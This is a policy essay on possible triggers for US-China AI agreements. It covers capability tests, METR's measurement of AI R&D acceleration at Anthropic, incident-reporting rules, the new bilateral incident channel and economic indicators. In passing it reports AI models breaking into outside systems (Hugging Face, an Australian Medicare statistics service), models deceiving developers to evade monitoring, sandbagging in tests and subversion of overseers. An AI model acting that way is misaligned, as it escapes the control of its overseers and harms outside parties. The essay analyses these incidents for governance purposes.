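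Each dangerous-capability test covers one threat. In cybersecurity, testers can give a model copies of real programs and count how many it breaks into without help. Biology is harder to test because nobody can responsibly let a novice try to make a pathogen. Testers can instead give two groups of novices a harmless laboratory task and let only one group use the model. If 10% succeed without the model and 30% with it, the model has tripled the success rate on that task, but testers must still judge how much it would help a novice make a pathogen.

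Cyber tests have already influenced policy. Iran Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic limited access to their latest models in June 2026 after the Trump administration reviewed them for cybersecurity. In this case, a capability finding led to a stronger response than the compute thresholds in law require. But these were American companies, which the administration can pressure to cooperate.

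### Measuring the automation of AI research

Ordinary benchmarks are a poor measure of AI R&D automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of them cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. A model that does well on them may still add little in a real company, where people have to fit its output into their own work. Benchmarks also don't show whether safety research is speeding up as much as other research, or how many AI errors human reviewers miss.

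Chan and his co-authors therefore propose more than a dozen metrics that companies could collect about themselves. One is the capital share of research spending, which is the part spent on things like computing power rather than on people. A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers has a capital share of 75%. If AI systems take over more of the work and the split becomes $9 billion and $1 billion, the share rises to 90%. A jump in chip prices would also raise it, so it needs to be read alongside other metrics.

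Another metric is how researchers divide their time. If they write less code and spend more hours checking what AI systems wrote, automation has advanced, regardless of benchmark results. The list also includes "subversion incidents", in which an AI system works against the people overseeing it. The remaining metrics include staff surveys, the number of researchers, the division of computing power between uses, and randomised trials comparing people with AI systems.

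Chan and colleagues do not think any one of these indicators tracks automation reliably, and they recommend reading them together. They would worry, for example, if a company began to use AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI-written work, though either change alone could be harmless.

Governments would receive the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps only as industry-wide totals. Outsiders could use public sources to estimate the number of researchers and how computing power is divided. But changes in these two figures are among those with the most innocent explanations. For example, a company may cut staff because it is short of money.

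Metrics still need thresholds. At a two-day workshop, 20 experts agreed on two thresholds for AI development that runs largely without people. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents both. Its co-authors include researchers at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab as well as at Western institutes, which is some limited evidence that Chinese and Western specialists can accept the wording.

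AI agents reach the first threshold when they "automate most internal research and engineering", meaning that a company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. For example, a company has crossed the threshold if the layoffs would reduce its output by 30% and losing the agents would reduce it by 40%. By then, developers should understand in detail how their systems are trained and tested, and should have tools to catch agents that misuse computing power.

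The second threshold concerns speed, and has four parts:

- AI agents can improve themselves or other systems quickly, for instance within a year.
- The improved systems could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- The improvement takes less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training at the time.
- It requires no more human help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give.

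Before that point, developers should quickly tell their own governments about any catastrophic risk that emerges and be able to protect their software from well-resourced thieves. Workshop participants accepted that AI might never cross this threshold.

Clymer and colleagues describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They would be difficult to use as triggers, because no company will lay off half its researchers to measure the loss, as the first would require, and nobody should test the second by experiment. The group suggests tracking indirect measures of the first, such as how much code AI agents write, whether they can do tasks that take people weeks, and how helpful staff find them. A treaty would need numerical cutoffs for these measures, and the workshop did not set any.

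### Adjusting compute limits to measured capability

A practical weakness of capability triggers is that a government can't order a company to build a model that scores exactly 180, because the score is known only after training. The company can control how it uses its computers, however, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed combining capability triggers with controls on computer use. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote the proposal in about a week in response to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

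The proposal would require AI companies to spend, say, at least 70% of their computing power on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, or 50,000 chips for a company with a million H100-equivalents. Because the safety research must be published, no one would have to decide what counts as safety research, which is hard to do. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would pay for all of it and give the results to its competitors. The group still assumes that honest safety research would advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5% of computing power on capability research.

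Nobody knows in advance how much progress 5% allows, so the government would track models' capabilities with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, perhaps weighted towards AI R&D. It would keep some of the tests private so that companies could not train for them. If models improved faster than intended, it would raise the minimum shares.

This approach would suit an escalation agreement because the parties could monitor capability, which is closer to the danger, and limit compute, which is easier to control. Adjusting the share also matters because a fixed share would provide most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models can help with safety research.

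The group also suggests barring companies from using any model for AI R&D until nine months after its training ended. A more complicated version would bar the use of any model above a set score on the index. The group's preferred long-term rule would limit risk itself, for which capability is only another proxy. For example, each company might have to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1% per month, as estimated by outside assessors. But the group concedes that these estimates depend on judgement, and that companies would press the assessors to lower them.

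All members of the group would start aggressive pacing at about the point they call "Automated Coder", when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI. The workshop's first threshold uses the same comparison, but with only half the staff. The group's median forecasts for reaching Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030.

Every version requires auditors with extensive access inside the companies, partly because a developer might train its models to underperform in tests. In August, it was still an open question whether outsiders with such access could measure AI R&D automation at all, and METR's staff had just begun to try.

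### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and put in as much work as two or three full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. METR took no money, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

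Anthropic shared a good deal of internal information with METR. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds staffing data and employee surveys, and notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

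METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR compared the rate at which scores rose before and after October 2025, and the answer depended a good deal on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress relative to the earlier period |
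|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also cautions that tasks with clear answers may not represent the messier work people do.

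Once unreleased internal models are included, progress can no longer be read as steady apart from a single jump with Mythos. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes that someone looking only at public models could have read it that way.

METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

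A doubling on an index may hide a much larger change in how people work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and efficiency gains. Suppose both used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate. For the overall pace of progress to double, efficiency then has to improve three times as fast as before, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Finding efficiency gains takes research labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power does not speed up, three times the gains require nine times the labour.

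Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gives her own range as four to nine. She raises it to about ten because the easiest ideas run out, and says the figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. If Cotra is roughly right, researchers' time would reflect automation far more strongly than the index does.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redacted material includes the forecasts for future models, the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

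Under the terms, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain, so publishing it would not have settled every question.

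### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic had its own threshold for AI R&D automation, and METR's access allowed a rare comparison between what a company knew and what it told the public. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the baseline pace, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

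METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since the report.

The public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

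METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls an early warning threshold. A reader of the public report would have thought the models were still well short of that threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra, after reading the later assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed it by November.

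The company adopted that view within days, but on different grounds. On 26 October, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened to it. On 10 November, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

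Letting forecasts trigger stricter rules has a clear advantage, because benchmark scores reveal faster progress only after the research behind them is over. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than results. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models, the size of the acceleration or its date, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. A treaty that relied on forecasts would leave each government to announce its own.

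The declaration also imposed fairly few new duties on Anthropic. The company said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. Its policy calls for closer recording and monitoring of AI development at this stage, but Anthropic does not commit to acting alone on the more demanding measures it recommends for the industry. One case proves little, but it fits the company's earlier complaint that heavy duties discourage honest declarations. Securities law may also have encouraged honesty, since it makes companies liable for misleading investors.

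### Whether a rival could have such access

METR's work shows that a small outside team can measure AI R&D automation, at least roughly, in less than three months. But the team was from an American nonprofit, and the company invited it in and decided what the team could publish. A Chinese inspector in San Francisco or an American inspector in Hangzhou would have none of these advantages.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions applies most strongly to a rival state. If the evidence could speed up other developers, showing it to Beijing could speed up Chinese ones, and China would have the same worry about methods its companies discovered first. Companies therefore have the most reason to hide the evidence most likely to convince a rival state that they had crossed a threshold. Testing a rival's released models avoids this problem, but METR's clearest sign of acceleration came from unreleased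 ones. Companies can volunteer more evidence, as OpenAI did in November when it published its record of pretraining loss, but they choose what to disclose.

To keep the evidence secret, inspectors whom both governments accept could examine all of it and report only whether a company had crossed the threshold. METR's arrangement came close to this, since METR could state its main conclusions without the redacted material. But AI Futures Project expects agreeing on auditors to be harder for Washington and Beijing together than for Washington alone, and human inspectors would remember any valuable methods they saw. The group points out that operators could erase an AI auditor's memory afterwards. Each government would then want proof that the other had not tampered with the auditor, which neither could easily provide at present.

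The AI Futures Project's more radical answer is to publish all AI research under an international agreement. This would leave fewer secrets for inspectors to steal and make verification much easier. But it would also require the country with the better methods, at present probably the United States, to give them away before knowing whether the agreement would last.

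## The case for waiting for effects: incident reports and economic signals

Rival states would not need to see each other's research secrets if they waited for AI to have effects that outsiders could notice. The stricter rules would begin after a sufficiently serious accident, or once AI had changed the economy by an agreed amount. There are good arguments for waiting, although accepting some harm before acting sounds reckless.

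Effects leave evidence that the developer doesn't control. Anthropic could redact its forecasts, but if an AI system shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital has its own logs, and its patients and the police also know about the shutdown. That makes the shutdown harder for a government to deny, although it can still deny that AI was responsible.

An agreement based on effects also doesn't require a theory of where danger comes from. To treat training compute as a sign of danger, negotiators have to accept that more compute makes a model more capable and that more capable models do more harm. If a model has just broken into a power company, they don't need to predict whether one could, and it doesn't matter whether anyone tested for that ability. A rule triggered by any event in which an AI system kills people covers causes that nobody foresaw.

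Visible harm also makes governments willing to act on dangers they have known about for years. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, but states adopted a binding convention only after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and then took just five months.

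The case for waiting depends on small harms coming before large ones. The nuclear industry had the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 before it had Chernobyl, and humanity survived both. If humanity could not recover from the first serious AI accident, a trigger based on accidents would come too late.

### What counts as a reportable incident

An incident trigger needs a definition that both governments would apply in the same way. In 2024 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, such as a model's failed attempt to take over a server. An agreement that counts hazards gives more warning, but the governments may disagree about which events could plausibly lead to harm.

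The European Union's AI Act mostly requires harm. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, has a narrower category, the "critical safety incident". Three of its four kinds require harm: deaths or injuries after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The fourth applies even without harm, when a model deceives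 its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test meant to provoke it doesn't count.

China has no equivalent law for frontier models, but its cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, sort incidents into four grades. An incident belongs in the top grade if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than 100 million people or directly causes losses of more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million). Deadlines for the first report vary a great deal:

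| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Death | 10 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
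| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity rules | Incident in one of the top three grades | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |

These deadlines are for reports to a company's own government. California keeps the reports confidential and plans to publish only an anonymous annual summary, so Beijing would learn little from them. Under an international agreement, one government would also have to tell the other what was reported.

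### Nuclear accidents as a model

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident provides that step for nuclear power, and both the United States and China belong to it. Its terms reflect how the Soviet Union handled the Chernobyl accident. Reactor 4 exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not announce it. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden found radioactive material that had not come from their plant, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening.

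Under the convention, a state must notify others "forthwith" of an accident that releases or is likely to release radioactive material, if the release may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident. The state then supplies what it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather and its protective measures. States may choose whether to notify others of accidents with nuclear weapons.

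The convention sets no numerical threshold for how much radiation matters to a neighbour. This vagueness is tolerable because the only duty is to share information, and a state that reports too much loses little. It would be a bigger problem in an escalation agreement, where a report could oblige a state to restrict its own companies.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the IAEA and an OECD agency introduced in 1990, is more precise. It has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island is at level 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are at level 7. National officials rate an event by its effects on people and the environment, the loss of radiological barriers inside a plant, and the failure of safety measures. An event in which several safety measures failed but nobody was harmed can reach level 3.

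An AI scale could work in a similar way. A model that disables its own monitoring in a laboratory would get a low rating for failed safeguards. One that reaches an outsider's computers would get a higher rating because it has crossed a barrier, and one that shuts down a hospital would be rated higher still. The parties could require a notice at the lowest level, a joint technical briefing at the next, and limits on development only near the top. This would let them respond to near misses without treating each one as a disaster.

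Ratings can take time, though. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on 12 March 2011, raised the rating to 5 six days later, and raised it to 7 only on 12 April. A treaty could have obligations start at the first provisional rating and let governments relax them if the final rating is lower.

### The break-ins disclosed in July 2026

The most important AI incidents so far are the break-ins by internal models that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, which led both companies to pause training for a time. The Californian and European rules would not have clearly covered them. OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In California, a break-in like this by an internal model would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the model also injured someone or deceived its developer. The European rules mainly cover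 models that companies put on the European market.

OpenAI has described another case, in which one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. The service provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

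The July disclosures had political effects that no benchmark score has produced. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and some members of Congress demanded hearings, according to the Center for American Progress. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a Georgetown University research centre, calling the Hugging Face attack the "most visceral evidence" yet of how people might lose control of an advanced model. The Center wanted American officials to begin their September talks with China by giving a technical briefing on the attack and then taking questions from the Chinese.

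The break-ins give some support to the hope that small harms will come first. They revealed a dangerous ability and a failure of containment, apparently without killing anyone. If the two governments had already agreed on a trigger such as "an AI system breaks into an outside organisation's computers without a human instruction to do so", it would have fired in July at the latest. It could have fired in June, when the Australian case occurred, but only if someone knew about the case then and would have reported it.

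Chinese models have had incidents too. Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He thought this helped to make "the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology" (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). As an American official, he has an interest in saying so. But if he is right, one embarrassing leak helped persuade the Chinese in a way that years of argument about scaling laws had not.

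An incident trigger should probably depend on how severe incidents are, not how many occur. If stricter rules began after, say, ten reported break-ins, the country whose companies reported honestly would reach ten first, and its rival could stay below the threshold by looking for break-ins less carefully.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have begun to build a way to report incidents to each other, but not a way to act on them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) traces the talks to the presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026, where they agreed to a new round on AI safety. Before the September session, the United States suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress thought that was far too weak and called for an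 "AI red phone" to share urgent concerns in real time.

Bessent made a similar proposal to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although these were the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen. China's official account mentioned AI but included no response to the proposal.

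Trump and Xi adopted the idea at their Washington summit later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical:

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
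| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the State Council kept "AI". The difference may only reflect taste, but it could matter if someone later argued that an accident with an ordinary AI system was not an "SI incident". Neither government said which incidents would qualify or what a notice would contain.

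The presidents also agreed to a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could matter for AI, because an army that finds an intruder in its networks may not know whether a foreign government or a runaway model is responsible.

The details were still unsettled in October. A week after the summit, Axios published an interview in which Bessent said he planned to propose a notification process and expected Beijing to agree. He said the earlier talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups' use of AI for cyber or biological attacks. He also said that AI executives who warn they could lose control of their models "should slow down."

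Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said either government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to compare how they review advanced models before release and how they keep people responsible for oversight. China's public summary of the dialogue did not include these topics.

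A week later, EconoTimes found that neither government had published a threshold for alerts, named who would staff the channel, or explained what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

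Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement. Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed global rules that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

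The clearest result concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This limit applies without any indicator having to cross a threshold. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that in the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

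By early December, neither government had publicly reported a separate November session of the AI dialogue, and no alert threshold had appeared. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The channel would be a useful foundation for an incident trigger because both governments have accepted that each has a legitimate interest in some of the other's AI accidents. It is still weaker than the nuclear convention because it doesn't describe the accidents it covers. To turn it into an escalation agreement, the governments would have to define an incident, set grades of severity and decide which rules each grade would trigger. The channel needs only the definition to work as a hotline, so they could start there.

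### Four kinds of economic signal

Incidents are sudden, while economic effects build up and appear in statistics that companies and governments already publish. Four kinds of figures might serve as indicators. The triggers in this table are illustrations, not anybody's proposals:

| Signal | Who publishes it, and how often | A possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and chip purchases | Large technology companies and Nvidia, quarterly; TSMC's total sales, monthly | Investment by a country's five biggest AI spenders exceeds 5% of its GDP |
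| AI company revenue | Companies listed in the US, quarterly; in Hong Kong, at least twice a year | Sales by a country's AI developers exceed 2% of its GDP |
| Electricity demand | US and Chinese energy agencies, monthly; International Energy Agency estimates for data centres, about yearly | Data centres use more than 10% of a country's electricity |
| Employment and output | US and Chinese statistical agencies, monthly for unemployment and quarterly for GDP | Jobs in an occupation fall by a fifth in two years while its industry's output rises |

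Investment is an input, since companies buy chips before they can train anything on them, but it is also an economic signal because it reflects investors' expectations of AI sales. Those expectations can be wrong, as they were in the late 1990s, when telecoms companies laid far more cable than their customers then needed. Chip purchases also reflect trade policy. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. A treaty that tracked only Nvidia's sales to China would therefore miss any Chinese chips bought instead.

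Revenue is a closer measure of what AI can do, because customers stop paying for a model that performs well in tests but badly at work. But a dangerous model may have no customers. The models in the July break-ins were internal, and a company that used its best model only to speed up its own research would report no sales from it. Chinese developers also give away many of their models, so DeepSeek could have a large effect on the world while earning little. DeepSeek is also privately owned and publishes no accounts, and even listed companies sometimes restate their revenue.

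Electricity use is physical and hard to fake, but national totals are too coarse to reveal AI computing. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so a million of them running all year would use about 12 terawatt-hours (TWh). China uses about 10,000 TWh a year, and ordinary growth of 5% adds 500 TWh. A million chips would therefore use about 0.1% of the total, too little to distinguish from that growth. Electricity data become useful only when an agency reports data centres separately, and even then most of data centres' electricity has historically gone to work other than AI.

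Employment and output are the figures voters care about most, and people can understand them without knowing anything about AI. A good trigger would combine the two. In a recession, jobs and output usually fall together, whereas automation should let output rise while jobs disappear. If an industry's output grew 10% while its workforce shrank by 20%, each remaining worker would produce 37.5% more. That would be hard to explain without a new technology. But people could still argue about which technology was responsible, and the data arrive late.

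Growth in the whole economy is simpler to measure, but the threshold needs to be well above past growth rates. China's economy grew by 10% or more in every year from 2003 to 2007, long before modern AI, so a 10% trigger would have fired repeatedly when AI wasn't the cause. In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined "explosive growth" as more than 30% a year for the world economy, about ten times its recent pace. A trigger at that level would almost never fire falsely, but AI would already have transformed the world by the time it fired.

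A government that would have to accept stricter rules also publishes the jobs and GDP figures that could trigger them. China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after it reached a record 21.3%, and resumed in January 2024 with a method that excluded students. In August 2025, Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. Neither episode proves that the numbers were false, but both would give a rival reason to doubt official figures.

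### Economic triggers in domestic policy

Governments already use economic triggers at home. Under the American extended unemployment benefits programme, workers in a state can receive up to 13 more weeks of payments if the share of insured workers claiming benefits averages at least 5% over 13 weeks. That average must also be at least 120% of the average for the same period in the previous two years. If the earlier average was 4.5%, the share has to reach 5.4%.

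Comparing unemployment with earlier years was meant to separate a new crisis from a permanently weak economy. But in a long slump, high unemployment becomes the baseline, and the benefits can stop while people are still out of work. In 2010, Congress had to let states look back three years instead of two. An AI trigger that requires progress at twice the previous rate would have the same defect, since after a few years of rapid progress, another rapid year would look normal.

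In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a simpler rule, under which the government would send money to households when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The rule had closely matched past American recessions. In the summer of 2024 it signalled another, but none came, and Sahm had cautioned that the signal might be misleading. Even an indicator with an excellent record can fail when conditions change, and economic indicators of dangerous AI have not yet been tested.

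Some proposals apply this kind of thinking to AI. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested a "windfall clause". AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits if these became enormous, for instance more than 1% of the world's output, a threshold that now exceeds $1 trillion a year. In October 2025, Anthropic published policy ideas arranged by how badly AI disrupts work, with new taxes and national investment funds for the more severe cases. The following month, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that contained no trigger but would supply data for one by making large companies report layoffs caused by AI every quarter.

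These proposals concern domestic policy or the sharing of profits. None would make one state tighten its AI rules because of an economic change in another, perhaps because unemployment mostly hurts the country that has it, and that country can respond with taxes and benefits without asking a rival to do anything. If a Chinese model put a million Chinese clerks out of work, the US government would have little reason to restrict American companies, though it would have more reason if the model broke into American computers.

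## The case that no indicator will bind rivals

Counting chips, testing models and reporting accidents all require one state to check what another tells it. Sceptics of arms control think this checking is the obstacle, because a government that lets a rival inspect it closely enough to be sure usually reveals information it needs to keep secret. If that is true of AI, negotiators could choose the best available indicator and still fail to agree.

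### What inspectors learn besides compliance

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that two rivals could keep the same balance of power and save money if both stopped building weapons, yet they rarely do. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state could remove the fear by opening its territory to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states refuse to let inspectors in.

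In their model, one state may secretly arm while the other watches. Under a deal, the watching state rewards its rival for not arming and withdraws the reward if it discovers a violation. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future payoffs, the rival will keep the deal only if:

(p + d × (1 − p)) × reward ≥ p × gain − cost

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. The gain is what the new weapons are worth to the cheater, and the cost is what the effort takes. Suppose the reward is worth 30, the gain 100 and the cost 2. If a secret effort has a 20% chance of success, the deal holds as long as the watching state would detect at least 50% of efforts that haven't yet succeeded. If the chance of success rises to 30%, the watching state has to detect about 90%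 of them.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. A government that hides a training run or understates its chip stock is the cheater here, and rapid progress in AI makes it more likely to gain an advantage before anyone notices.

The security requirement limits how much monitoring a state can accept. Inspectors who confirm that a base contains no banned missiles also learn how to attack it. If they learn enough, their government may gain more from using that knowledge than from keeping the deal. If a state can safely accept monitoring that detects at most 70% of violations, a deal is possible with a rival that needs 50% detection, but not with one that needs 90%.

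In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side could respond. The speed of AI progress therefore rules out an agreement only if it forces states to accept more monitoring than is safe. In one respect, though, the model makes AI agreements look easier than they are, because Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never flags a compliant state as cheating, while real indicators produce false triggers.

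Iraq illustrates the trade-off. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, and that failure contributed to the invasion of 2003.

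Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because they would reveal its own weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which their spies could track without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only arms that each superpower could monitor by itself.

These cases are evidence only against indicators that need inspectors. They also fit what Washington and Beijing have done so far. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that their AI dialogue and incident channel include no verification or enforcement, and so do not amount to arms control. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this, but two governments that didn't want limits would behave the same way.

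### Why AI may be harder to inspect than a reactor

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties, which they assessed for 24 military technologies, to explain why some technologies are much harder to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector who examines a widely used technology will learn about much more than the agreement covers.

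| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements possible with outside monitoring or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear materials | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons |

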